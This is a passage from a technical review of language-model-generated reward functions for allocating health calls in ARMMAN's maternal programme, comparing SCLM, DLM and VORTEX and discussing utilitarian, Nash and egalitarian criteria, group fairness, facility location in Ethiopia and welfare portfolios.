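Verma and colleagues ran SCLM on the same requests with each of the three criteria. They tested each criterion with both ways of scoring candidates, simulation and a language model's ratings, and compared the six resulting versions with simpler methods. Gemini Pro wrote all the reward functions.

### The simulated programme

Each composite prompt asks for priority for women with high or low values of two features, chosen from age, income and education. There are three pairs of features and four combinations of high and low for each pair, which makes 12 prompts. Verma and colleagues ran every prompt on 15 simulated populations of 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks, so each average below covers 180 runs. They repeated this in a synthetic domain, where the three features have no real-world meaning and chance determines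 how people behave without calls.

The ARMMAN domain uses real data on the women's features, and the researchers estimated how the women behave without phone calls from the records of a January 2022 study. Those records contain too few calls to estimate the effect of a call reliably, so the researchers simulated it. They set the average effect of a call on a woman's chance of being engaged to a weighted sum of her age, income and education, then added random variation. One set of weights was 0.8 for age, −1.5 for income and 1 for education. Another set gave age a weight of 10, and a third gave education a weight of 10.

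These weights make calls implausibly powerful. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, as in the synthetic domain, a call to someone with the middle value on all three raises her chance of being engaged by an average of 0.15 under the first set of weights and 4.75 under the others, although a probability can't rise by more than 1. The paper doesn't say how the simulation handles this, but if it caps the probability at 1, a call would make at least seven in eight people in two of the three synthetic datasets certain to be engaged the following week. Because the weight on income is negative, a call under the first set of weights would on average reduce engagement for most people at the top of the income scale, yet half of the prompts that mention income are requests to prioritise these people. The percentages below are therefore useful for comparing methods but don't predict what mothers in ARMMAN's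 programme would gain.

### The measure and the main results

SCLM selects the candidate with the best alignment scores. Grading it on those same scores would have given it an unfair advantage over methods that never see them, so Verma and colleagues used a separate measure. They took "high" and "low" to mean the most extreme band of each feature, and calculated how much the utility of the women in that band changed compared with the default policy. Each run gives two percentage changes, one for each clause. The paper reports their sum and the lower of the two. (Its appendix heads both sets of columns "minimum", but the first set fits the paper's description of the sums.)

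The last column shows the average change for the better-served group, which is the average sum minus the average minimum because there are only two clauses. The figures after ± are standard errors. "Single query" means asking the language model for one formula and using it. "DLM with worked examples" adds examples of how to choose between formulas for a request with one clause.

| ARMMAN domain | Sum (%) | Worse-served group (%) | Better-served group (%) |
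|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | −0.9 ± 1.4 | −7.3 ± 0.7 | 6.4 |
| DLM | 6.2 ± 1.6 | −5.3 ± 0.8 | 11.5 |
| DLM with worked examples | 4.3 ± 1.7 | −5.0 ± 0.9 | 9.3 |
| Simulator scorer, utilitarian | 21.5 ± 1.8 | 2.2 ± 0.9 | 19.3 |
| Simulator scorer, Nash | 20.6 ± 1.8 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 18.5 |
| Simulator scorer, egalitarian | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 9.4 |
| Rating scorer, utilitarian | 8.7 ± 1.3 | −6.5 ± 0.6 | 15.2 |
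| Rating scorer, Nash | −0.7 ± 1.3 | −9.9 ± 0.7 | 9.1 |
| Rating scorer, egalitarian | 8.2 ± 1.7 | −1.6 ± 0.8 | 9.8 |

With the simulator scorer, SCLM did better than DLM on both measures under every criterion. DLM left the worse-served of the two priority groups 5.3% worse off on average than if no priorities had been requested. The utilitarian version of SCLM turned that loss into a small gain, although it doesn't aim to protect the worse-served group, and it also helped the better-served group more than DLM did.

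The results in the synthetic domain are less encouraging.

| Synthetic domain | Sum (%) | Worse-served group (%) | Better-served group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLM with worked examples | 7.6 ± 1.5 | −9.3 ± 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Simulator scorer, utilitarian | 28.9 ± 2.1 | −2.3 ± 1.0 | 31.2 |
| Simulator scorer, Nash | 28.3 ± 2.4 | −4.1 ± 1.2 | 32.3 |
| Simulator scorer, egalitarian | 16.4 ± 2.0 | −1.2 ± 1.0 | 17.6 |
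| Rating scorer, utilitarian | 14.3 ± 1.7 | −4.0 ± 0.8 | 18.3 |
| Rating scorer, Nash | 9.5 ± 1.7 | −6.0 ± 0.8 | 15.5 |
| Rating scorer, egalitarian | 11.4 ± 1.6 | −4.9 ± 0.7 | 16.3 |

SCLM again did better than the baselines, but the average for the worse-served group is below zero in every row. A user who asked for two priorities could expect one of the groups to end up worse off, even under the egalitarian criterion, though the average loss there is close to the margin of error. Adding worked examples to DLM slightly raised the sum, which Verma and colleagues report as an improvement, but the average for the worse-served group fell from −7.8% to −9.3%.

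The 180 runs share 12 prompts, built from only six clauses, and three sets of call effects. The standard errors are calculated as if the runs were independent, so the uncertainty about a new kind of request is larger than the tables suggest.

### What the egalitarian criterion changed

In the ARMMAN domain with the simulator scorer, switching from the utilitarian to the egalitarian criterion cut the sum from 21.5% to 11.5% and left the minimum unchanged, so on this measure the women the criterion should protect did not benefit. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 17 percentage points to 7, but only because the better-served group gained less.

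This could not happen if the scores were accurate. The paper counts 20 candidates for each prompt and population, which implies that all the versions chose from the same pool. Another criterion could then match the egalitarian one's average minimum only by picking an equally high minimum every time. The scores must therefore have measured something different from what the evaluation measured.

One likely difference is the meaning of "high" and "low", which the language model was free to interpret when it wrote the yardsticks for the simulator scorer. In the synthetic domain, its instructions said that low values could mean the lowest band or the lowest three. If a yardstick covers several bands, the egalitarian criterion balances those broader groups, so the most extreme bands may not benefit.

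A check in the appendix supports this explanation. Verma and colleagues recalculated the results with "high" and "low" covering the two or three most extreme bands of each feature. The table shows the ARMMAN results with the simulator scorer, in per cent.

| Criterion | Sum, 1 band | Sum, 2 bands | Sum, 3 bands | Minimum, 1 band | Minimum, 2 bands | Minimum, 3 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
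| Utilitarian | 21.5 | 10.6 | −3.4 | 2.2 | −1.2 | −4.4 |
| Nash | 20.6 | 10.2 | −4.4 | 2.1 | −1.6 | −4.9 |
| Egalitarian | 11.5 | 7.9 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −2.0 |

With the broader groups, the egalitarian criterion does protect the worse-served group. It leads the utilitarian criterion by 1.5 points with two bands and 2.4 points with three, and the standard errors of these averages are all below half a point. With three bands it also has the higher sum. Verma and colleagues describe the results of this check as "very similar trends". That fairly describes SCLM's lead over the baselines, but the order of the criteria on the sum has reversed.

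The utilitarian selections seem to have concentrated their gains in the most extreme bands, partly at the expense of the neighbouring ones. The two formulas for feature A in the previous section show how this can happen, since the narrower one shifted utility from the second-lowest level to the lowest.

The choice of measure therefore depends on what a planner means by "older". The age bands in the ARMMAN domain run from 10–20 to 51–60, so only women over 50 count as "older" in the main measure. A health worker who asks for priority for older mothers probably doesn't mean only them. In one example from Verma and colleagues, women over 50 account for about 1% of all utility and women in the top income bracket for another 1%, compared with 14% for the youngest age band. A few redirected calls can greatly change the percentage for such a small group, and the main measure gives it as much influence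 as a group ten times its size. For many requests, the two-band and three-band results are probably closer to what users want.

### The odd results for the Nash criterion

Verma and colleagues describe the Nash criterion as similar to the utilitarian one but slightly inferior. It came close to the utilitarian criterion with the simulator scorer in the ARMMAN domain. However, its average for the worse-served group was lower than the utilitarian average in all 12 comparisons, which covered two domains, two scorers and three group widths.

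With accurate, positive scores, the Nash criterion can't do worse than the utilitarian criterion on this measure. The utilitarian pick has the highest sum in the pool, so another candidate can have a higher product only if its two scores are closer together and its worse-served clause scores higher than the utilitarian pick's worse-served clause.

Errors in the scores could have caused the reversal. With the simulator scorer, negative gains could also have caused it, because the product can't handle them properly. They can't explain the results with the rating scorer, which are worse, because ratings from 1 to 5 are always positive. Ties between candidates with the same ratings may have contributed to those results, but the paper doesn't report how ties were broken. Until the cause is known, the results with both scorers are weak evidence about the Nash criterion itself.

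### How much the scorer mattered

Replacing simulation with ratings lowered both the sum and the minimum under every criterion in both domains. The losses varied widely. The table shows them for the ARMMAN domain in percentage points, and its last row shows the effect of changing the criterion.

| Change | Effect on sum | Effect on minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator to rating scorer, utilitarian | −12.8 | −8.7 |
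| Simulator to rating scorer, Nash | −21.3 | −12.0 |
| Simulator to rating scorer, egalitarian | −3.2 | −3.7 |
| Utilitarian to egalitarian, simulator scorer | −10.0 | −0.1 |

A good scorer tends to help both groups, so a user who cares about either should prioritize having one. The choice of criterion affected the sum about as much but had almost no effect on the minimum, at least when only the most extreme bands count.

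Changing the criterion had a different effect with the rating scorer, and that effect varied by domain. In the ARMMAN domain, switching from utilitarian to egalitarian raised the minimum by 5.0 points and lowered the sum by only 0.5 points. In the synthetic domain, the same switch lowered both. It would be hard to advise a health planner from results that differ this much between two domains.

Verma and colleagues say that SCLM with the rating scorer still did better than all three baselines. The synthetic results support this, but the ARMMAN results support it only for the egalitarian version. The utilitarian version had a higher sum than DLM but a lower minimum. The Nash version did worse than DLM on both, and the worse-served group lost more under it than with a single query and no selection.

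The rating scorer and DLM both rely on the language model's judgement, so comparing them shows what SCLM gains by splitting that judgement up by clause, which affects how much credit its social choice part deserves. In the ARMMAN domain, the utilitarian version with the rating scorer had a sum 2.5 points higher than DLM's and a minimum 1.2 points lower, but neither difference is clearly larger than the margin of error. Most of SCLM's advantage there appears only when simulation supplies the scores. In the synthetic domain, splitting up the judgement did seem to help.

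Two further comparisons would have made the source of the improvement clearer. A random pick from the pool of 20 would show how much any selection rule adds. The best pick according to the evaluation measure itself would show how much the scorers missed, and whether the pools in the synthetic domain contained any option that avoided the negative minimums.

### What the averages hide

The utilitarian and egalitarian versions can select very different formulas, even though their average minimums in the ARMMAN domain are nearly the same. Verma and colleagues plot one pool of candidates from the synthetic domain, for a request to prioritise agents with a low value of feature B and agents with a low value of feature C. The utilitarian criterion selected a formula with a much stronger effect for the second group, while the egalitarian criterion selected a far more balanced one. Plain DLM and DLM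 with worked examples both picked formulas that another candidate dominated.

This is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how often the criteria disagreed, but the averages suggest that disagreements were common or very large. If the utilitarian and egalitarian criteria had selected different formulas in only a tenth of the ARMMAN runs, the sums in those runs would have had to differ by about 100 percentage points to produce an average difference of 10 points. The criterion could therefore matter much more to the women in a particular programme than the similar minimums imply.

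### Selecting trained agents by total or by Nash welfare

A more recent experiment applies the same kind of choice to trained agents rather than to formulas written by a language model, so each score belongs to an agent rather than to a clause. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of agents to play games that require cooperation. They tried many training settings and chose which to keep, once by the group's total return and once by its Nash welfare. Nash welfare here is a geometric mean of the agents' returns, with 1 added to each return so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero.

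In the game Clean Up, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing unless an agent cleans a river, which earns no points. Mohamed and colleagues tested 108 settings for groups of five agents, with three training runs per setting, then retrained the winning settings on eight new runs.

| Selected by | Apples eaten | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
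| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Selecting by Nash welfare instead of total return reduced the number of apples by less than 4%, well within the margin of error, and raised the poorest agent's share from almost nothing to nearly an equal share. The agents selected by Nash welfare also shared the eating and cleaning much more evenly than those selected by total return, where some ate while others did most of the cleaning.

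Such a large difference was not typical. Across groups of three, five and seven agents in Clean Up, the same setting scored best on both measures for 45 of the 63 learners that Mohamed and colleagues tuned. Among the weaker settings, more apples usually meant a more even division, because when the total was low, hardly any agents ate. The measures diverged only among the productive settings, where a group of five collected more than roughly 1,000 apples.

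The Nash selection caused a larger loss in Commons Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten. For one type of learner, it reduced the total from 271 apples to 209, about the same total as for agents with no concern for others, and raised Nash welfare from 15 to 30. Mohamed and colleagues call this a failure of the measure, since it achieves equality by lowering production. That seems too harsh, because the poorest of the seven agents went from 0.3 apples to 27. In the ARMMAN domain, the egalitarian criterion halved the sum without any such improvement on the main measure.

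Selecting on noisy results also caused trouble here. For one type of learner in Clean Up, the setting chosen by each measure in the tuning runs did better on the other measure in the new runs. The setting chosen by Nash welfare produced 1,710 apples, compared with 1,405 for the setting chosen by total return, but its Nash welfare was slightly lower (61 against 65). The margins of error are wide enough for this to be chance, but SCLM faces the same difficulty when its measures don't match what the user wants.

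### Results from newer language models

No one appears to have used a newer language model to repeat SCLM's comparison. Later work on similar problems has studied other questions. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) keep a programme's original reward function and have a language model write an addition to it, which the model revises using feedback on the results. They object that DLM and SCLM replace the original reward and so may sacrifice the programme's main goal. Their method is meant to spare users from setting trade-off weights, whereas SCLM requires them to choose a criterion. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses reward functions for ARMMAN's programme to test a way of fine-tuning language models, and judges the functions by how often a separate reward model prefers them. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed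 Bandits* (2026) lists trade-offs between several objectives as a subject that still needs systematic study.

Several generations of language models have appeared since Verma and colleagues ran their tests. A more capable model would probably write better yardsticks and give more reliable ratings, so the large gap between the two scorers is the result most likely to change. It might also write better candidates, which could lift the minimums in the synthetic domain above zero. But the budget would still be 210 calls a week, and the criteria would still select different candidates wherever the best remaining ones favour different groups.

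## Fairness between clauses and fairness between people

The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian criteria balance the clauses of a request, not the women in the programme. The egalitarian criterion therefore protects the worst-served clause, whether it concerns a handful of women or half the programme.

Suppose a programme has 2,100 women, of whom 1,000 have low incomes and 100 are older. Twenty belong to both groups, so 1,020 belong to neither. Under the default policy, women in each group average 6 good weeks out of 12, for a total of 6,000 good weeks among low-income women and 600 among older women. A 10% gain is therefore 600 extra good weeks for low-income women and 60 for older women. The candidate pool has two formulas, Broad and Even.

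| Formula | Low-income gain | Older gain | Extra weeks, low-income | Extra weeks, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 12% | 8% | 720 | 48 |
| Even | 9% | 9% | 540 | 54 |

The egalitarian criterion selects Even, because its minimum is 9% and Broad's is 8%. Under Even, low-income women have 180 fewer good weeks than under Broad, and older women have 6 more. Concern for the worst off can't justify this, since both groups started with the same average. The sum and the product both select Broad, but they don't count women equally either. In the sum, a good week for a woman in only the older group counts ten times as much as one for a woman in only the low-income group.

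The scores are group totals, so they don't show whose good weeks increased. A woman in both groups could lose out even though each of her good weeks counts twice. If Broad cut her from 6 good weeks to 4 while the other women in each group gained more than 2 in total, both clauses would still show a gain.

A woman in neither priority group has no effect on the scores, even if she is worse off than the average woman in either group. For example, a 24-year-old whose income is slightly too high to count as poor might listen in only 2 weeks out of 12. If one formula took 100 good weeks from the 1,020 women outside both groups and another took 1,000, the adjudicator would rank the two equally whenever their scores on the clauses matched.

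### Applying the criteria to groups of people

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applies the minimum and the product directly to groups of people. Its example is a diabetes programme with too few blood sugar monitors. Some patients respond quickly to a monitor, some respond less, and some lower their blood sugar without one. Every patient is counted in exactly one group. The method measures how well each group does, not how much it has changed, so the group with the minimum is the worst-off group.

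In a small example of theirs, two groups share two monitors. With b monitors, the weaker group's outcome is 2b + 1 and the stronger group's is 4(b + 1). Maximising the minimum outcome gives both monitors to the weaker group, for outcomes of 5 for the weaker group and 4 for the stronger. Maximising the product gives one to each group (3 and 8), and maximising the total gives both to the stronger group (1 and 12).

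To account for group size when maximising the minimum, Killian and colleagues divide each group's total by its number of members. Dividing doesn't change which allocation maximises the product, and they show that maximising the product heavily favours small groups. As an extreme example, suppose 210 calls are shared between separate groups of 1,000 and 100 people, each call produces one good week, and nobody has any good weeks without a call. The product of the two totals is highest when each group gets 105 calls, which gives the small group ten times as many per person. To correct for this, the researchers resample people to make the groups equal in size, work out an allocation, and scale it back to the real sizes. In simulations of three domains, their methods made outcomes 3 to 5 times more balanced between groups than earlier methods did, with little loss of total utility.

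Balance between groups still allows imbalance within them. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) lists several rules that protect individuals instead, such as helping everyone at least once in each fixed period. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021) proposes ProbFair, which gives each person a fixed chance of help at every step, within limits the planner sets. With 210 calls a week for 2,100 women, a lower limit of 0.05 would commit half of the calls, and each woman would have at least a 46% chance of a call within 12 weeks. Because the chance is fixed, it doesn't change when she stops listening. Killian and colleagues add that guaranteed access doesn't ensure balanced outcomes, since some of the help goes to people who would do well without it.

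### Side effects on features nobody mentioned

A priority can also systematically harm people outside the request. In one test, Verma and colleagues gave DLM the prompt "Prioritize agents with low income". Low-income women gained under the formula it picked, but highly educated women had fewer good weeks than under the default policy, although the prompt didn't mention education. They call this an unintended utility shift and attribute it to correlations between features. If few highly educated women have low incomes, calls that move to low-income women will mostly move away from highly educated ones.

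SCLM lets the user add a clause, such as "do not change the utility distribution for education", for each feature the request leaves out. The adjudicator scores each of these clauses with the earth mover's distance between the feature's utility distribution under the default policy and its distribution under the candidate. If each band of the feature is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

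Suppose education has three bands, and two candidates change each band's share of all good weeks as follows.

| Policy | Low | Middle | High | Distance from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Short move | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Long move | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.2 |

Both candidates give the low band another tenth of the good weeks. The short move takes it from the next band, a distance of 0.1 × 1, and the long move takes it from two bands away, a distance of 0.1 × 2. A measure that only added up the changes in each band would be the same for both. Because the bands are ordered, the distance also equals the sum of the gaps between running totals. For the long move, the running totals are 60% and 90%, against the default's 50% and 80%, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2.

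A smaller distance should earn a higher score, and the adjudicator rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 within the pool. Scoring by distance gives small groups little protection. Moving all the utility of women over 50, about 1% of the total in the earlier example, into the next age band would add only about 0.01 to the distance, while moving 5% of the total between two larger neighbouring bands would add 0.05. If the distance compares shares, it also won't reflect a general decline, because cutting everyone's good weeks by a tenth leaves the shares unchanged.

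### What the no-shift clauses achieved

Verma and colleagues added these clauses to all 18 of their prompts, six with one priority and 12 with two. They used the simulator scorer and the utilitarian criterion, and asked DLM in words to avoid shifts. The gain below is the average percentage change for the priority groups, which follows the paper's text, although the paper's table labels the column a sum.

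| Method | Gain, ARMMAN (%) | Shift, ARMMAN | Gain, synthetic (%) | Shift, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM, priorities only | 6.8 ± 0.9 | 0.302 | 0.1 ± 1.1 | 1.150 |
| DLM, asked to avoid shifts | −0.3 ± 0.7 | 0.276 | −1.9 ± 1.3 | 1.173 |
| SCLM, priorities only | 13.1 ± 0.9 | 0.316 | 9.3 ± 1.5 | 1.218 |
| SCLM, no-shift clauses | 15.4 ± 0.9 | 0.099 | 10.0 ± 1.1 | 0.239 |

The paper doesn't give the unit of the shift. Values above 1 in the synthetic domain are probably not distances between shares, because the average unit of utility would then have moved by more than one band out of five on features unrelated to the request. The figures can still be used to rank the methods.

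With the added clauses, SCLM cut the shift by more than two thirds in both domains. Asking DLM for the same thing in words reduced its shift in the ARMMAN domain by only 0.026, about one standard error, and wiped out the gain for the priority groups. The printed prompt suggests why. The language model has to compare 19 band totals for each candidate with those of the default policy, judge how far each unmentioned feature has moved, and weigh that against the priorities, all in a single answer. (In the printed example, the two candidates have identical totals in every band, so there was nothing to choose between.)

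An extra objective appeared to help the priority groups, which is odd. Both versions of SCLM seem to have had the same pools, and the priorities-only version already picks the reward function with the highest sum of priority scores. If the scores were accurate, no other choice could have produced a larger gain.

Chance may explain part of this. The gain in the ARMMAN domain rose by 2.2 points. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.3 points, so the rise would be less than two standard errors. A paired comparison might have been more precise, because both versions ran on the same prompts and populations, but the paper doesn't report one.

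The mismatch between the scores and the evaluation measure could also have produced a real improvement. When the language model answered a request about young mothers with a formula based on schooling, the formula would have shifted calls between education levels. A no-shift clause on education would have lowered its score and made the adjudicator more likely to select a formula based on age. The clauses may therefore have worked partly as a check on misread requests, but Verma and colleagues didn't test this.

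### Adding total utility as a clause

The other clause SCLM offers is "maximise the total generated utility". It counts every good week once, whoever has it, so the women outside both priority groups count as much as everyone else.

| Method | Gain, ARMMAN (%) | Total utility, ARMMAN (%) | Gain, synthetic (%) | Total utility, synthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM, priorities only | 6.8 | −6.2 | 0.1 | −5.4 |
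| DLM, asked to maximise the total | 3.4 | −5.7 | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| SCLM, priorities only | 13.1 | −5.4 | 9.3 | −2.8 |
| SCLM, total-utility clause | 8.9 | −3.9 | 13.2 | −0.6 |
| SCLM, both kinds of clause | 11.5 | −3.9 | 9.2 | −1.0 |

In the ARMMAN domain, the clause cut the overall loss from 5.4% to 3.9% but lowered the gain for the priority groups from 13.1% to 8.9%. Verma and colleagues write that it brought significantly larger gains for the priority groups as well as higher total utility, which is true compared with DLM but not compared with SCLM without the clause. In the synthetic domain, both measures improved. Verma and colleagues also write that the version with both kinds of clause had low unintended shift, but the table for that test has no figures for shift.

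Whether the trade-off in the ARMMAN domain was worthwhile depends on the size of the groups. Suppose the priority groups produce a tenth of all utility. Their 4.3-point loss then lowers the programme's total by about 0.4 points. Since the total still rose by 1.5 points, everyone else must have added about 1.9, or more than four good weeks for each one the priority groups lost. A health planner might accept that if the priority was only a loose preference, but refuse it if the priority groups were women at serious medical risk.

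All these tests used the utilitarian criterion. Under the egalitarian criterion, the added clauses would often have no effect. Priority scores are gains such as 0.10, while side-effect scores run from 0 to 1, so a priority clause will usually have the lowest score unless the candidate is among the worst in the pool for shift or total utility.

### VORTEX: keeping the programme's own objective

VORTEX, Xiong and Tambe's method, keeps a programme's original reward function. The language model writes only a small bonus or penalty for each feature value, applied when a woman with that value gets a call, such as +0.02 for older mothers. The planner then maximises the original reward plus these adjustments. After each round, the system compares total utility and the favoured group's share of calls with the previous round. It turns the differences into written advice, for example to raise the bonus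 for patients under 25, and adds it to the next prompt.

Xiong and Tambe prove that, under certain assumptions, this loop settles on a Pareto-optimal balance between total utility and the requested pattern of calls. The proof assumes that the planner always finds the best policy, which a Whittle index planner isn't guaranteed to do. It also assumes that the measure of mismatch with the request is convex. The most important assumption is that the written advice points, on average, roughly in the direction of improvement.

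A log in the paper gives reason to doubt this. With a bonus of 0.02 for older mothers and a penalty of 0.01 for younger ones, older mothers' share of calls rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, and utility fell by less than 1%. In the next round the model wrote the same numbers, yet utility fell slightly again and the share rose to 54.0%. Those changes were presumably simulation noise, but the system fed them back as if they were results. It also recommended a larger bonus to reach a 50% share, although older mothers' share was already above that.

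Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee puts no limit on the loss of total utility. A policy that gave up a third of all good weeks could be Pareto-optimal if every other policy that matched the request as closely lost more. The theorem also requires the model's reading of the request to correspond to some fixed weight between the two objectives. Users don't have to state this weight and can't inspect it.

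The public health test used 800 simulated mothers, 100 of each of eight types, and 400 calls a week, so half the mothers could get a call each week, compared with a tenth in SCLM's tests. Under the original reward, low-income mothers made up half the population but got only 22% of the calls. A request to favour them raised their share to 75% but lowered total utility. The 22% figure also shows a weakness of no-shift clauses, which treat the default policy as the standard even when it strongly favours one group.

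Over five rounds, VORTEX kept total utility fairly steady after an initial drop. DLM's utility fluctuated and collapsed at one point, when its share of calls to the favoured group peaked. Xiong and Tambe didn't run SCLM. They class it with DLM as a method without multiple objectives, although SCLM's total-utility clause is an additional objective. Each test request named only one group, so the results don't show how VORTEX would divide calls between two groups.

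### A guaranteed minimum in Ethiopia

*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does limit the loss, which it measures in people. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading basic health posts to offer services such as care during childbirth, but it can afford only a few upgrades at a time. The paper's method, LEG, combines a standard planning algorithm with a language model that reads experts' written advice. Coverage is the number of people within two hours' walk of a suitable facility, and each person counts once.

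1. A greedy algorithm chooses b sites one at a time, always taking the site that adds the most people.
2. The language model reads this plan and the advice, then proposes how many sites each district should have, moving one or two sites at a time.
3. The algorithm chooses exact sites again. For roughly the first αb of them, it accepts the best site in the model's chosen districts only if that site adds at least β times as many people as the best site anywhere. Otherwise it takes the best site anywhere. After that, it follows the model's district plan.
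4. The model reads how coverage and the district totals have changed, writes feedback for itself, and returns to step 2.

The settings α and β run from 0 to 1. Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final plan covers at least a fraction 1 − e^(−αβ) of the largest number of people that any b sites could cover. The best b sites would together close the whole gap between current and best coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/b of it. Each protected choice therefore closes at least β/b of the remaining gap. With 20 sites, α = 0.5 and β = 1, ten protected choices leave at most 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the gap, so the plan reaches at least 40% of the best coverage. Setting both α and β to 1 guarantees about 63%, and setting α to 0 guarantees nothing.

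Trabelsi and colleagues tested LEG on population data for three regions, Afar, Somali and Benishangul Gumuz. Raising α generally increased coverage and reduced agreement with the advice, though going from 0 to 0.25 brought little benefit in Afar. In another test, written feedback produced closer agreement with the advice than numerical feedback, but slightly lower coverage. They report that both versions met the coverage guarantee, but this test used α = 0, where any plan would meet it.

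The agreement figures are weak evidence about real experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 20 sentences of advice, playing four imaginary experts and including deliberate contradictions, and it also wrote the function that scored agreement with the advice. That function combines the scores for individual sentences, so an expert who wrote ten sentences could have twice the influence of one who wrote five. The coverage guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the number of people within reach of a facility.

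SCLM could include a similar minimum without a new algorithm. The adjudicator could discard every candidate whose simulated total utility is more than, say, 3% below the default's, then apply the chosen criterion to the rest. Unlike a total-utility clause, a fixed minimum would prevent a large gain for a priority group from outweighing a large overall loss. The limit would matter in practice, since the average loss in the ARMMAN domain was 3.9% even with a total-utility clause.

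## How to choose the criterion

A health planner who uses an adjudicator has to choose a criterion instead of a reward function. If the options are the p-means, the planner has to set p, which is hard to do by intuition. As p falls, the selection among the earlier candidates A (1.60, 0.95), B (1.30, 1.20) and C (1.22, 1.21) changes from A to B at about 0.39, and from B to C only at about −57. Lowering p from 0.45 to 0.35 therefore halves the gain for low-income women and turns a 5% loss for older women into a 20% gain, while lowering it further to −50 does not change the selection.

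The switching points also depend on the pool. If A scored 0.98 for older women instead of 0.95, it would stay ahead of B until p fell to about −0.09. A planner who relied on p = 0.2 to rule out losses for older women would then get A, which still involves such a loss.

With three clauses, lowering p can change the winner and then change it back. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows that if d scores count equally, two options can swap places up to d − 1 times as p varies. For example, if Peaked scores 1.00, 1.00 and 1.90 and Spread scores 0.98, 1.40 and 1.45, Peaked has the higher sum (3.90 to 3.83) and the higher minimum, but Spread has the higher product (1.99 to 1.90). As p falls, the winner changes from Peaked to Spread at about 0.48 and back to Peaked at about −34.

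### A small set that covers every p

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues propose that planners look at a few policies instead of setting p. They call a set of policies a portfolio if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the set achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible welfare. (The planner sets this α, unlike the earlier α, which measured scoring errors.) Their main algorithm builds the set by starting at the egalitarian end and increasing p.

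1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of objectives, and find the best policy for that setting. With two clauses and α = 0.95, p₀ is about −13.5.
2. Check whether this policy's welfare at p₀ is at least α times the best welfare that any policy achieves at p = 1. If it is, the policy covers the whole range and the search is over.
3. If it isn't, search between p₀ and 1 by repeated halving for a higher setting up to which the policy is still good enough.
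4. Find the best policy for that new setting, add it to the set, and repeat the check and the search from there.

The method works because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. Between two values of p, the current policy's welfare is therefore at least as high as at the lower value, and the best achievable welfare is no higher than at the upper value. If the current policy's welfare at the lower value is within a factor α of the best at the upper value, this one comparison shows that the policy is within that factor of the best for every p in between.

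A policy that is best at the starting point p₀ is also within a factor α of the best for every p below p₀, including the minimum, because the p-mean of any N scores at p₀ is at most 1/α times the lowest score. Since p₀ is finite, every score affects the p-mean, so the algorithm can't select a dominated policy, whereas the plain egalitarian criterion can.

For A, B and C with α = 0.95, the algorithm stops at the first check. B is the best candidate at p = −13.5, with a p-mean of 1.236. The best welfare at p = 1 is A's average of 1.275. B's 1.236 is more than 95% of that (1.211), so B alone is enough for the whole range of p. B never falls below 98% of the best welfare, while C could fall to 95% and A to 79%.

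The proof that portfolios stay small relies on a similar argument. Each time the search has to stop before p = 1, the best achievable welfare has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α since the previous setting. If all rewards lie between L and U, the total rise is at most U/L, so the number of policies is at most about

1 + 2 ln(U/L) / ln(1/α)

The bound doesn't depend on how many policies or objectives there are. That is useful when a planner could train endless policies, but much less so for a pool of 20 formulas. If U is four times L and α is 0.9, the bound is 27, which is more than the whole pool. For a known pool, the ratio of the best average score to the best minimum can replace U/L, because the proof uses only that ratio. For A, B and C the ratio is 1.275/1.21, which gives a bound of three policies at α = 0.95. The bound would stay at three if the pool had thousands more formulas, provided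 none had a higher average or minimum than the current best.

The method suits an adjudicator because it can work with a finite pool of precomputed policies. Finding the best policy for a given p then only requires going through the pool. Once the adjudicator has filled in the table of scores, trying another p takes almost no time, provided the scores are positive.

### What the portfolios achieved

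Kim and colleagues tested the method on ARMMAN's calling programme and on simulations of disaster relief and a taxi service. The ARMMAN test was the same size as the tests of the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM). According to an appendix, the 200 reward functions in its pool came from SCLM, so a language model wrote them. For disaster relief, the researchers generated 10,000 policies for dividing aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, based on hand-written priorities such as the lowest income or the greatest unmet need.

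For each set of policies, the table gives the lowest fraction of the best welfare that the set achieved at any p. Kim and colleagues compared their main algorithm with three alternatives: a lighter version that needs only one search per policy, the best policies for randomly chosen values of p, and policies drawn at random from the pool.

| Setting and size of set | Main algorithm | Lighter version | Random values of p | Random policies |
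|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMMAN, 1 policy | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| ARMMAN, 2 policies | 0.982 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| ARMMAN, 5 policies | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.635 |
| Disaster relief, 1 policy | 0.706 | 0.885 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| Disaster relief, 2 policies | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Disaster relief, 5 policies | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.627 |

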